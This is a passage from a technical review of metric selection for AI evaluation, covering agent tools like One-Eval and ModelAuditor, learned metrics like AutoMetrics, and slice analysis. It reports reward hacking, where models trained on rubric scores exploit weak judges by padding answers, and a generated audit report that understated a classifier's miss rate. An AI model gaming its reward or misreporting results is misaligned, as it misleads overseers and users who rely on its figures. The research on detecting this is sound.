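Some choices in this plan are questionable. MATH-500 consists of competition-level problems, which require more than light reasoning. In the prompt for choosing part of a dataset, Shen and colleagues also write that a benchmark with many subjects, such as MMLU, normally needs all of them, but they tell the model to pick one representative subject for simplicity. This may not affect MMLU, because One-Eval loads ready-made settings for common benchmarks. But with a less common benchmark, a user who asked for broad coverage could get a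 score from a single subject.

### What the test of 100 requests measured

Shen and colleagues ran One-Eval on 100 written requests in six areas, including mathematics, code and safety, without correcting anything by hand. In 99 cases, One-Eval understood the request and found at least one benchmark. In 85 of those, it also got the dataset settings and column mapping right, and in 84 it completed the plan by identifying the task type and proposing metrics. The median time was about 11 minutes.

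Most of the failures were in the dataset settings, and only one of the 85 requests that got past that stage failed later. But this is little evidence of whether the metrics were any good, because the runs stopped before any model was evaluated, and Shen and colleagues didn't compare the proposed metrics with an expert's choice. One-Eval can also fall back on a default set of metrics, so it is unlikely to propose none.

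A full plan could still rely on weak metrics. One code metric in One-Eval's library checks only whether a program parses and how complex it is. Another, for use when there are no tests to run, measures how closely the program's text resembles a reference solution. A program can score well on both and still give the wrong output.

The form One-Eval fills in also has no field for the decision the user faces or for how bad each kind of error would be. A user can mention these in the request, and the metric prompt includes the user's requirements. But the prompt's decision rules start from the benchmark's task type and sample data, so two users who disagree about how bad a false alarm is could easily get the same metrics.

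### The effect of asking for as many metrics as possible

In the metric prompt, Shen and colleagues set no limit on the number of metrics and ask for "as many suitable metrics as possible", especially secondary ones. With five benchmarks and eight metrics for each, a report would have 40 scores per model.

Some of those scores would be near-duplicates. One-Eval has several metrics that check whether a mathematical answer is equivalent to the correct one. A reader may take high scores on all of them as separate pieces of evidence, although the metrics grade the same answers in almost the same way.

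Long lists of metrics also produce more differences by chance. Suppose two models are equally good, and each metric has a 5% chance of showing a statistically significant difference between them. With 20 independent metrics, the chance of at least one such difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Metrics calculated from the same answers aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but it still rises with the length of the list. A longer list also gives someone who already prefers one model more chances to find a metric on which it scores higher.

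The labels help with this because One-Eval assigns them before any results exist. A reader can compare models on the primary metric and use the others only to explain the result. This works less well if there are several primary metrics, which the prompt allows.

Extra metrics take little effort to calculate once the answers are stored, and one may reveal a problem that nobody expected. A sensible compromise would be to calculate many metrics but show only a few at the front of the report.

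### ModelAuditor's debate over metrics

Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, present ModelAuditor, an agent that tests medical image classifiers before deployment. The user supplies a trained model and a sample of labelled images. The agent, which runs on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then asks whether the task is a yes/no decision or has more labels, whether some classes are rare, which kind of error is worse, and whether the probabilities need to be well calibrated. The answers form a problem fingerprint, a structured list of the properties that affect which metrics suit the task.

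Two sub-agents then debate the metrics. One proposes a set and the other points out what is missing, until neither has further objections. They follow rules condensed from Metrics Reloaded, an expert framework for choosing metrics in image analysis. For example, the rules suggest balanced accuracy or the Matthews correlation coefficient if classes are imbalanced.

Kuhn and Buettner print part of a debate between two sub-agents about metrics for detecting the spread of breast cancer. Both sub-agents had proposed sensitivity and negative predictive value (the share of negative predictions that are right). Only one had proposed the Brier score, and only the other had proposed specificity and log loss. They agreed to keep all three, and the final list had at least eight metrics. Its length isn't surprising, since the critic's job is to find omissions and neither sub-agent is assigned to cut the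 list.

Agreement between two sub-agents is also weak evidence when both run on the same model, since they may have the same blind spots. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, which studies agents that imitate consultations between doctors, similarly argues that clinicians need to know whether the agents checked the evidence and dealt with their disagreements, as well as what they agreed on.

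Kuhn and Buettner report that ModelAuditor's metrics matched independent experts' choices 100% of the time across three tasks. They don't say who the experts were or how many took part, and elsewhere they describe the check as a manual review against the Metrics Reloaded checklist. The agent had its own copy of those rules, so the result shows that it can turn a plain description into the metrics the rules prescribe. That is useful, but it doesn't test the rules themselves. One of them recommends average precision, a standard way of calculating AUPRC, when classes are highly imbalanced. McDermott and colleagues and Van Calster and colleagues argue against this advice, so an agent could follow its rules perfectly and still recommend a disputed metric.

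### The melanoma audit

After choosing metrics, the sub-agents hold a second debate about which image changes to simulate. They choose from 22 types, including brightness, rotation, blur and compression. ModelAuditor applies the chosen changes to a sample of the data, by default 10%, and recalculates the metrics. The language model then uses the table of results to write a report on where the audited model fails, what this could mean in practice and how to retrain it. An audit takes 5 to 10 minutes on a laptop and costs about 50 cents.

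Kuhn and Buettner demonstrated this on a leading melanoma classifier that the user planned to run on smartphone photos from rural clinics. The audit found that modest changes in brightness reduced the classifier's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. It worked best when the image was slightly zoomed in and the lesion was centred. It was also overconfident, with an average gap of about 11 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy.

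The researchers then looked at the training images, which were mostly well lit and centred. They also tested the classifier on a separate dataset with messier photos, where its AUROC was more than 15% lower. This fits the audit's warnings, but the new photos differed in lighting, framing and background, so it's unclear which of these caused the drop.

The generated report also wrongly told the user, "Under typical clinic lighting, this model would miss every third melanoma." A sensitivity of 0.47 means that the classifier misses 53 melanomas out of 100. Even at the original sensitivity of 0.59, it misses 41. The drop in sensitivity doesn't explain the figure either, because the classifier lost about a fifth of the melanomas it had previously caught. Kuhn and Buettner repeat the one-in-three figure in their own text and never reconcile it with the sensitivity.

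The mistake makes the classifier look much safer than it is. A clinic where doctors also examine the patients might accept a classifier that misses one melanoma in three but reject one that misses more than half. The test also doesn't support the phrase "typical clinic lighting", because it changed the brightness of stored images and didn't measure the lighting in any clinic.

The language model had the correct numbers, since ModelAuditor passes it the full table of results. But Kuhn and Buettner prompt it to include tables in the report only if they would significantly help the user, and to mention only the important numbers, so a reader may have nothing to check the prose against. It would be safer to calculate figures such as the miss rate in code, print the table next to the text and have a person compare the two.

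Keeping a record of how the agent got its results also helps. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had a language model look for misused metrics in 200 research projects run by AI agents. Half of the projects misused metrics, in some cases because the researchers had planted the problem. The model was right 49% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, which is no better than guessing. Its accuracy rose to 73.5% when it also had the logs and code. One-Eval saves its plans, settings and individual answers, so a reviewer could make this kind of check.

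### Retraining on ModelAuditor's advice

ModelAuditor also recommends image changes to add during training so that the model learns to handle them. Kuhn and Buettner tested this advice on four types of neural network and three medical tasks, comparing it with training without added changes and with AutoAugment, a general-purpose set of random image changes. The table gives the average over the four networks on data from new hospitals or clinics.

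| Task and metric | No added changes | AutoAugment | ModelAuditor's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer spread in tissue slides, balanced accuracy | 86.1% | 92.0% | 93.7% |
| Chest X-rays, AUROC | 0.742 | 0.773 | 0.776 |
| Skin lesions, AUROC | 0.785 | 0.730 | 0.809 |

The largest gain was for a vision transformer on the tissue slides. Its balanced accuracy was 98.3% on data from a familiar source but 73.8% at the new hospital, and retraining raised the second figure to 88.4%. Retraining therefore recovered 14.7 of the 24.5 lost points, or about 60%. In their summary, Kuhn and Buettner say the advice recovers "15–25%" of lost performance, but the 15% seems to be in percentage points.

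Compared with AutoAugment, the advantage was small for tissue slides and tiny for X-rays. It was large only for skin lesions, where AutoAugment lowered AUROC for three of the four networks. Kuhn and Buettner write that AutoAugment also worsened the Brier score on that task, but in their results it improved the score for two of the four networks. People make this kind of mistake too, so reports they write also need to be checked against the numbers.

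These results are evidence that the agent gives reasonable advice about training. They provide little evidence about its choice of metrics, since it could have given the same training advice alongside a worse list of metrics.

### How to test a metric recommender

A proper test would check whether the recommended metrics match experts' choices, stay the same when the user rewords the request, and lead to good decisions.

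Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, gave language models the background and method of 300 machine-learning papers and asked them to plan the experiments. A judge model, GPT-5.2, then scored the proposed metrics from 0 to 5 against those in each original paper. A score of 2 means the primary metric was right but some secondary ones were missing, and 3 means all of them were right. GPT-5.2 with web search had the best average, 2.62. All the models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

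The judge's scores for metrics agreed fairly well with a human expert's on a sample of 60 plans, at 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. However, Liu, Wu and colleagues had revised the scoring rubric until agreement was high enough, so this figure is probably too high.

The comparison has other weaknesses as a test of recommenders. Researchers sometimes choose metrics out of habit, as Reinke and colleagues found among competition organisers, so a model that departs from the original paper may be improving on it. The rubric allows for this by giving a 5 to metrics better than the paper's. But it deducts points only for missing or wrong metrics, so a model could score well by listing every plausible metric. If an expert picks four metrics and an agent proposes twelve that include those four, a fair test should report both that the agent found 100% of the expert's metrics and that only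 a third of its own list was needed.

Experts can also rate the outputs, rather than the list of metrics, to test how well each metric agrees with their judgment. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, three experts rated 72 reports from six agents. The benchmark's final overall-quality metric had a rank correlation of 0.83 with their ratings, compared with 0.60 for a simpler metric that treated all rubric items alike. People designed these metrics, but the same method would work for metrics that an agent recommends. It takes more effort than comparing lists, but it can show that an unusual metric is good.

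An evaluator can measure stability by rewording a request without changing its meaning and checking whether the agent selects different metrics. Luo and colleagues did something close to this with two systems that carry out research projects automatically. They invented a task of classifying sequences of coloured shapes and defined two equally valid metrics for it, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to sequences with many different colours. They then varied which metric the prompt listed first.

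When the shape metric came first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs. When the colour metric came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The system wasn't trying to look good, because it reported only the shape metric even when the researchers had added label errors that lowered the shape score. The AI Scientist v2 ignored both metrics in 30% to 60% of runs, depending on the setup, and used others such as F1 or training loss. Both systems ran on models that are now old, but the test is easy to repeat. For One-Eval, an evaluator could write several versions of each of the 100 requests and measure how much the proposed metrics overlap.

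Decision quality is the most important of the three measures and the hardest to test. For example, the hospital must choose between Model A, which never raises an alarm, and Model B. At a cost ratio of 0.1, it would choose A if the recommender suggested accuracy, although B has less than half the regret. It would choose B if the recommender suggested either net benefit or balanced accuracy, although balanced accuracy might be marked wrong in a comparison with an expert's list.

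At a cost ratio of 0.5, A has the lower regret, but balanced accuracy still favours B. A recommender that always suggests balanced accuracy for rare conditions would therefore help the first hospital and mislead the second. A test of decisions would reveal this problem if it included users with different costs.

*AgentSSL* (2026) covers metrics for choosing between models when there are few or no labelled cases. It scores each metric by its loss, meaning how much worse the chosen model is than the best one available. On one image dataset, a group of metrics had losses of 0% and 3% in one kind of task, but 15% and 39% in another. Methods that asked for at most 25 labels did much better than metrics that used none. So an agent that isn't sure which metric to recommend might help the user more by asking for a few labelled cases.

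To apply this test to One-Eval or ModelAuditor, an evaluator would need a pool of models, a set of users with stated costs and separate data for measuring the results. The evaluator would also have to specify how users choose a model from its metrics. Users can pick the model with the best score if there is one primary metric, but when eight metrics disagree, the choice depends on how each user weighs them, so the test would need real people to make it.

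## Learning a metric from human judgements

One-Eval and ModelAuditor mostly choose from existing metrics. That works for school maths problems and medical scans, which have right answers, but it is harder for an application that plans holidays or writes product descriptions. A week in Hawaii has no single correct plan, so the evaluator cannot compute accuracy. People can rate the plans, but careful ratings take time and money, and most users leave at most a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

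An evaluator can instead collect a small number of human ratings and build a metric that predicts them. The evaluator can then use the metric to score thousands of other outputs without collecting more ratings.

### Weighting existing metrics

The simplest method keeps existing metrics and learns how much each should count. In *MetaMetrics*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2024) rescale each metric to run from 0 to 1 and take a weighted sum. They find the weights by Bayesian optimization, which tries some weights, measures how well the sum agrees with human ratings, and uses the results to decide which weights to try next. They also test XGBoost, which fits a series of decision trees and can capture interactions between metrics that a weighted sum misses.

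Their main measure of agreement is Kendall's τ, which is the share of output pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is the level expected by chance.

On summaries of news articles, the best single metric, G-Eval, had a τ of 0.422, and the best combination had 0.447. G-Eval is an LLM judge (a language model that grades outputs). Without G-Eval and the other metrics that Winata and colleagues class as LLM-based, the best combination reached only 0.210, so the choice of metrics mattered much more than their weights. On question answering, combining metrics raised the score from 0.494 to 0.536. On translation, Winata and colleagues write that their metric outperformed every baseline when reference translations were available, but in their own results it tied with the best single metric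 (0.825) and scored slightly below a simpler weighted average (0.827).

### How AutoMetrics builds a metric

Reweighting existing metrics won't help much if none of them suits the task. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model to write new ones. It needs a task description and, ideally, 80 or more rated outputs. It works in four steps.

1. **Generate.** A language model proposes criteria and turns them into LLM judges. By default there are 17: ten that each grade one criterion, five with a rubric describing what earns each score, one with rated examples in its prompt, and one whose prompt an optimizer has tuned.
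2. **Retrieve.** The system adds these to a bank of 48 published metrics, each with a card describing its uses and limits. A text search and then a language model narrow the pool to the 30 most relevant.
3. **Regress.** The system runs the 30 metrics on the rated outputs and weights them by partial least squares, a form of regression. It keeps the five with the largest weights and fits them again. Finally, it drops any generated metric with a negative weight, since a generated metric is supposed to reward quality.
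4. **Report.** The user gets the chosen metrics with their descriptions, weights and correlations, and a warning if the correlation with the ratings isn't statistically significant. The judges' written reasoning is also available.

The third step looks for the weights w* that satisfy

w* = argmax cov(Xw, y)², with the squares of the weights summing to 1.

X is a table of standardized scores, with a row for each output and a column for each metric, and y is the list of human ratings. Xw is the combined score of each output. The formula picks the weights that maximize the covariance between the combined scores and the ratings, so that the two rise and fall together as much as possible. The weights need a limit because making them all bigger would otherwise increase the covariance.

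Partial least squares weights each metric in proportion to its own correlation with the ratings. Ordinary regression instead estimates what each metric adds to the others, and those estimates aren't unique when there are more metrics than ratings. Partial least squares avoids this problem, but it doesn't penalize overlap between metrics. In one published example, on travel plans, the two largest weights went to "Cultural and Local Integration" (0.196) and "Cultural and Local Experiences" (0.193), which seem to measure much the same thing.

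### Results on five tasks

Ryan and colleagues tested AutoMetrics on five sets of human feedback. The table gives Kendall's τ on test data, with Qwen3-32B as the judge model in every column except the last. DnA-Eval is an earlier method in which a language model picks three aspects to grade and sets their weights without seeing any ratings.

| Task | Best published metric | MetaMetrics | LLM judge | DnA-Eval | AutoMetrics | AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini |
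|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.246 | 0.127 | 0.294 | 0.042 | 0.316 | 0.321 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.327 | 0.204 | 0.334 | 0.260 | 0.342 | 0.324 |
| Product descriptions | 0.193 | −0.214 | 0.272 | 0.232 | 0.382 | 0.334 |
| Code suggestions | 0.138 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.071 | 0.145 | 0.160 |
| Travel plans | 0.074 | −0.119 | 0.276 | 0.353 | 0.365 | −0.034 |

With Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics had the highest correlation on every task. Ryan and colleagues report that its largest gain over an LLM judge was 33.4%, on product descriptions, but the figures in their table give 40%. The gain was about 7% for simplifying sentences and 2% for chatbots. The 95% confidence intervals of AutoMetrics and the runner-up overlap on four of the five tasks, so the evidence that AutoMetrics is better comes mostly from its ranking first on all five.

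On travel plans, AutoMetrics failed with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini. Its correlation was −0.034, while simply asking GPT-4o-mini to grade the plans gave 0.199. The dataset has only 72 rated plans, and 37 were for training, which left at most 35 for testing. With so few, a worthless metric could easily get anything from −0.23 to 0.23 by chance. But Qwen3-32B did well with the same 37 training plans, so the shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. A plausible explanation is that GPT-4o-mini's scores were noisier, and with so few ratings, some noisy metrics will match the ratings by accident.

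Ryan and colleagues also varied the number of training ratings from 5 to 640 on the three larger datasets. The correlation levelled off at about 80 ratings. With fewer than 80, AutoMetrics by default leaves out the published metrics and uses only generated ones, which were less likely to match the ratings by chance.

### Sensitivity and stability

A metric should also react to changes in quality and ignore changes that don't matter. To test this, Ryan and colleagues had a language model damage some outputs and rewrite others without changing their quality, for example by replacing words with synonyms. They then calculated two figures:

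- Sensitivity is the share of damaged outputs that score lower than the original.
- Stability is 1 minus the average absolute difference between the scores of the original and the harmless rewrite.

A metric that gave every output the same score would have a perfect stability of 1 but a sensitivity of 0, so neither figure means much alone. On the three datasets tested, sensitivity ranged from 81.0% to 97.8%, compared with 50% for random scores, and stability was also better than random. As a check, a colleague rated 150 original and altered sentence pairs by hand, and those ratings had a sensitivity of 83%.

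These results look much better than the correlations because deliberate damage is easier to spot than the ordinary difference between two decent travel plans. The metrics could therefore help catch regressions, even where they rank good outputs poorly.

### What a correlation of 0.15 to 0.38 allows

The best correlations (τ) with Qwen3-32B run from about 0.15 to 0.38. Without ties, a τ of 0.38 means that the metric puts 69% of pairs in the same order as the raters. A τ of 0.15 means 57.5%, and guessing would get 50%. The tasks at both ends of the range have yes/no ratings, which produce many ties and probably make these metrics look weaker than they are. This level of agreement isn't good enough to decide whether a particular travel plan is fit to send to a customer.

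A learned metric may be good enough to compare two versions of a system over many prompts. Suppose raters would prefer version B's answer on 70% of prompts. If the metric orders 69% of pairs correctly and its mistakes are random, B will score higher on 0.70 × 0.69 + 0.30 × 0.31, or 57.6%, of prompts. The evaluator would need about 170 prompts to distinguish that significantly from an even split. With a Kendall's τ of 0.15, which means ordering 57.5% of pairs correctly if there are no ties, the evaluator would need about 1,100. Human raters would need to judge only about 25, but scoring 1,100 prompts automatically may still cost less.

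This only works if the mistakes are random. If the metric favours long answers and B writes longer ones, more prompts will make the evaluator more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Newer judge models may well do better than GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B, which are now old. But people disagree about what makes a good travel plan, so no metric could match everyone's judgements perfectly.

### Do fixed libraries of metrics still matter?

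AutoMetrics selected 125 metrics over five runs on each of the five tasks with Qwen3-32B. It generated 103 of these itself, and the other 22 were published metrics. Twenty of the published metrics were reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score answers, so the rest of the 48-metric bank was almost unused.

This is a problem for a system like One-Eval, which relies on a fixed library, because the most useful metric for an unusual task may not exist yet. MetaMetrics' negative correlations on product descriptions and travel plans also suggest this, although it had only 57 and 37 ratings to learn from.

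The count exaggerates the case, though. Of the 48 published metrics, 29 compare an output with a reference answer, so they couldn't be used on the four of the five tasks that had no reference answers. In a separate comparison on validation data, published metrics alone did better than generated ones alone on chatbot helpfulness (0.376 against 0.308) and code suggestions (0.155 against 0.132). A few good reward models and a way to generate criteria would probably cover most of what AutoMetrics used.

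Fixed metrics also make it easier to compare results over time. Ryan and colleagues found that metrics generated with one judge model did worse on another, so they recommend repeating the whole process when a better judge comes out. The new scores won't be comparable with the old ones unless the evaluator also rescores the old outputs.

### People revise their criteria while grading

AutoMetrics treats the ratings as fixed, but *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira et al., 2024) found that people change their minds about what they want as they grade. The paper introduces EvalGen, a tool in which GPT-4 suggests yes/no criteria and the user edits them. GPT-4 then writes several versions of a test for each criterion, either as code or as a prompt for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the user gives some outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and EvalGen keeps the version of each test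 that agrees best with those grades.

The researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE, an automated system that doesn't ask the user about criteria. On 100 product descriptions, 51 good and 49 bad, EvalGen's four tests caught 73% of the bad ones, and SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On summaries of medical calls, EvalGen did as well as SPADE with three tests instead of five.

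Nine practitioners then tried EvalGen on a task of extracting names from tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two at first failed any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, then decided to pass outputs in which most entities were. Shankar and colleagues call these changes criteria drift. One participant gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with their earlier grades.

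Participants could also mean different things by the same rule. Two had a rule against hashtags, but one wanted "Nike" left out if it appeared in the tweet as "#Nike", while the other only wanted the # sign removed. EvalGen gave both the same code, which looked for the # sign and so suited only one of them. The nine participants gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 7 when asked whether the tests matched their grades.

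Criteria drift is a problem for any learned metric, because a person's first 20 ratings may follow a different standard from their last 20. Letting raters go back and change early grades would help, and several of the participants wanted to do this. New outputs can also change people's criteria, so their ratings of one model's answers may not predict how they would rate the next model's.

### Recovering the cost ratio from comparisons

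When a task does have right answers, it may be enough to learn how a person weighs different errors. In *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018) show someone the error counts of two classifiers and ask which they prefer. The answers reveal how much worse the person considers one kind of error than the other.

The method uses the fact that, for a calibrated model, the best decision threshold equals the cost ratio. As the threshold rises from 0 to 1, the person judges the results to be better up to some point and then worse. The search therefore splits the range into quarters, and the person compares the classifiers at neighbouring thresholds. Their answers show which half of the range to discard, and the search repeats on the remaining half. Each round takes four questions, so narrowing the range to less than 0.05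 takes five rounds, or 20 questions. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better.

They tested this only on simulated raters with known weights. On artificial data, the recovered weights were almost exact. On a dataset of 19,020 cases, the search came within 0.11 radians of the true weights at least 93% of the time. On a dataset of 569 cases, it failed between 7% and 43% of the time, depending on the model's settings, because a small dataset has fewer distinct sets of error counts to compare.

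Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, tried the method on ten people, using a model that detects breast cancer. They then asked each person to make 15 more comparisons. The recovered metric predicted between 73% and 100% of a person's choices, and at least 87% for nine of the ten. The study had no baseline, and some of the random comparisons may have been easy to predict. The participants were 25 to 28 years old and mostly had little or no knowledge of healthcare, so their answers are weak evidence of what doctors would choose.

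Still, the method got an answer that people couldn't give directly. All ten said that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. Their recovered cost ratios ran from 0.031, where one miss is as bad as 31 false alarms, to 0.359, where it is as bad as fewer than two. The hospital choosing between Models A and B would choose B under eight of the ten ratios and A, which never raises an alarm, under the other two.

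### Inherited bias

Learned metrics can copy the raters' biases. *Open Rubric System* (2026) points to this risk in methods that derive criteria from answers people preferred or rejected, since the criteria can pick up accidental features of those choices. A good correlation on test data doesn't show that a metric avoids this problem, because the test ratings usually come from the same people.

One of the metrics AutoMetrics produced for product descriptions rewards leaving out drawbacks, such as the fact that a cosmetic "may clog pores". This is what the graders wanted. The data came from Shankar and colleagues, who reasoned that negative remarks would hurt sales, and two of them had graded the descriptions. A shopper might have graded the same descriptions differently.

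Another metric, for travel plans, gives eating KFC at Christmas and the winter lights in Sapporo as examples of local traditions. These examples probably come from plans for trips to Japan among the few dozen in the training data, and they won't be much help in grading a plan for Hawaii.

These criteria are at least visible, so a developer who reads the report can delete the KFC example. A bias inside a reward model is much harder to remove. Ryan and colleagues recommend having experts remove doubtful metrics and collecting ratings from people who represent the eventual users. *PReMISE* (2026) proposes auditing a rubric-based judge for structure, reliability and resistance to manipulation, as well as for how well it fits people's preferences. *Open Rubric System* avoids the problem by writing criteria from the differences between two answers, without using labels that show which one people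 preferred.

### Training models on the metric

A metric may also stop working once developers train a model to score well on it. To study this, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer medical and science questions, using rubric scores as the reward (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*). GPT-4o-mini assigned these scores in some runs, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B did in others. A panel of three frontier models that played no part in training graded the same answers.

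With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training scores rose sharply while the panel's scores levelled off. Early in the medical run, all three panel members rejected 39% of the rubric items for which the model had just started getting credit. By the end they rejected 65%. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. A common mistake by GPT-4o-mini was to give credit for an item that required two things when the response met only one.

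However, a better judge can't fix an incomplete rubric. Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge in training, frontier models preferred the trained model's answers when grading by the rubric, but preferred the original model's when judging overall quality without it. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. AutoMetrics' travel rubric seems open to the same problem, because its top score requires at least five local experiences and three links, which a model could supply by padding the plan.

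The evidence is indirect, since Mahmoud and colleagues took their rubrics from an existing dataset instead of learning them from ratings, and models rather than people gave the final verdicts. Ryan and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they used AutoMetrics to improve the prompt of an airline customer-service agent. The agent's success rate on 25 test tasks rose from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% when they optimized for true success. But rewriting a prompt gives a model far less opportunity to exploit a metric than retraining it does. Ryan and colleagues had also fitted the metrics to the benchmark's record of which attempts succeeded, which is more reliable than people's opinions.

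Developers can watch for gaming during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a check that scores the model every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. If one judge is always too generous by the same amount, the gap between the scores stays constant, so a widening gap suggests gaming. To study such warning signs, Wang, Hao and colleagues plant known biases in a judge so that they can identify when a model starts to exploit those biases (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

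The most direct way to check a metric learned from human judgements is to have people rate some of the newly trained model's outputs and see whether the metric still predicts their ratings. If about 80 ratings are enough to build the metric, a developer can probably collect that many again after each major round of training.

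## Breaking results down by slice

An evaluator calculates the metric separately for each slice of the test set to find out where a model's errors cluster. Some evaluators fix the slices in advance, using properties such as a patient's age, the hospital that took the scan or the language of a question. Others start from the model's errors and look for what those errors have in common.

Slices fixed in advance are easy to interpret and stay the same across models, but they only cover problems someone anticipated. Searching through errors can reveal problems nobody expected, as well as patterns that arose by chance.

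### Slices fixed in advance

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is a well-known early example. It tested three companies' software for labelling faces as male or female, using photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist settled the skin-type labels, and the researchers compared four groups.

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
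| Overall accuracy | 93.7% | 90.0% | 87.9% |
| Error rate, darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Error rate, darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Error rate, lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Error rate, lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Breaking results down by sex and skin type together showed that Microsoft's error rate was 20.8% for darker-skinned women. Separate breakdowns would have shown only 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people.

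Overall accuracy also depends on who is in the test set. In Adience, an older face dataset, 7.4% of the people were darker-skinned women, compared with 21.3% here. If IBM's error rates in the four groups stayed the same, its accuracy on a test set with Adience's mix of people would be about 93% instead of 88%.

Most evaluators use whatever slices are easy to make. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) looked at the 20 most popular text projects on a platform for sharing evaluation results and found 17 kinds of slice. Almost all came from existing labels or a few lines of code, and the most common were subject area and text length. Medical researchers similarly make slices from patient records, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this misses any problem the records don't capture.

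### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that detects several conditions in chest X-rays, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The model's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87. But a radiologist who reviewed its errors found that many of the missed cases were patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition.

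The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The model's AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. It had apparently learned to detect the drains used for treatment. Since 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall AUROC mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The model performed worse on untreated patients, who needed it most because an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

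Nobody had recorded the drains, so no breakdown by age, sex or hospital would have isolated them. The researchers call this hidden stratification and describe three ways to look for it:

- Experts can list the important subtypes in advance and label them all. On hip fractures, this showed that a model with a sensitivity of 98.1% overall caught only 90.0% of subtle fractures. It takes a lot of work, and it misses any subtype that the experts forget.
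- An expert can look through the errors, as the radiologist did. This is quicker but depends on the expert noticing the pattern, which is hard if the subtype is rare.
- An algorithm can group similar cases and flag the groups with many errors. On the X-rays, drains were visible in 17% of the cases in the high-error group and 84% in the low-error group. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the same algorithm barely separated the subtypes that the researchers already knew about.

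### How Domino groups errors

Later researchers have mostly tried to improve the algorithms. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced a method with three steps.

1. **Embed.** A neural network turns each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts similar cases close together. The network also does this for text, so a photo of a bird ends up near the words "a photo of a bird".
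2. **Slice.** A clustering algorithm groups the cases using their embeddings, their true labels and the model's predictions. Cases in the same group therefore tend to look alike and to share the same kind of error.
3. **Describe.** Domino finds phrases whose embeddings are close to those of the group.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues set up 1,235 problems, each with a weak slice they already knew. In some, the slice was rare in the training data. In others, the model could rely on a misleading clue, like the chest drain, or the slice had many wrong labels. Domino beat earlier methods by 12 percentage points but still found the slice in only 36% of the problems.

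Developers train neural networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences between scanners. If that variation causes the errors, the embeddings may not contain enough information to group them, as *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* notes. The groups also often have no clear theme, so *HiBug2* (2025) starts from a list of describable attributes and forms the groups from those. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses the concepts that the model relies on. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) keep a person involved to confirm whether errors belong together. On several slices of a toxic-comment task, they got competitive results with only 2% to 10% of the available labels.

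These methods can do little about gaps in the test data. *GH-ESD* (2025) suggests that if a test set has only three photos taken in fog, statistics alone may not reveal a problem with fog, so somebody has to suspect it.

### What people conclude from a discovered slice

A slice is useful only if someone can correctly identify what its examples have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) with 15 computer-science students who knew some machine learning. The model detected objects in everyday photos. They produced 40 slices for five kinds of object, half with Domino and half with PlaneSpot, a similar algorithm, and added 20 sets of randomly chosen errors as a baseline.

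Each participant saw 12 of these sets, with up to 20 photos in each, and wrote a hypothesis about where the model does badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers looked for photos matching each of the 180 hypotheses and found enough to check 136. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photos was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photos of that object in general.

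| What participants saw | Correct hypotheses | Photos matching the hypothesis, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot slices | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino slices | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino clearly helped, but more than a quarter of the hypotheses based on its slices were wrong. PlaneSpot's advantage over random errors wasn't statistically significant.

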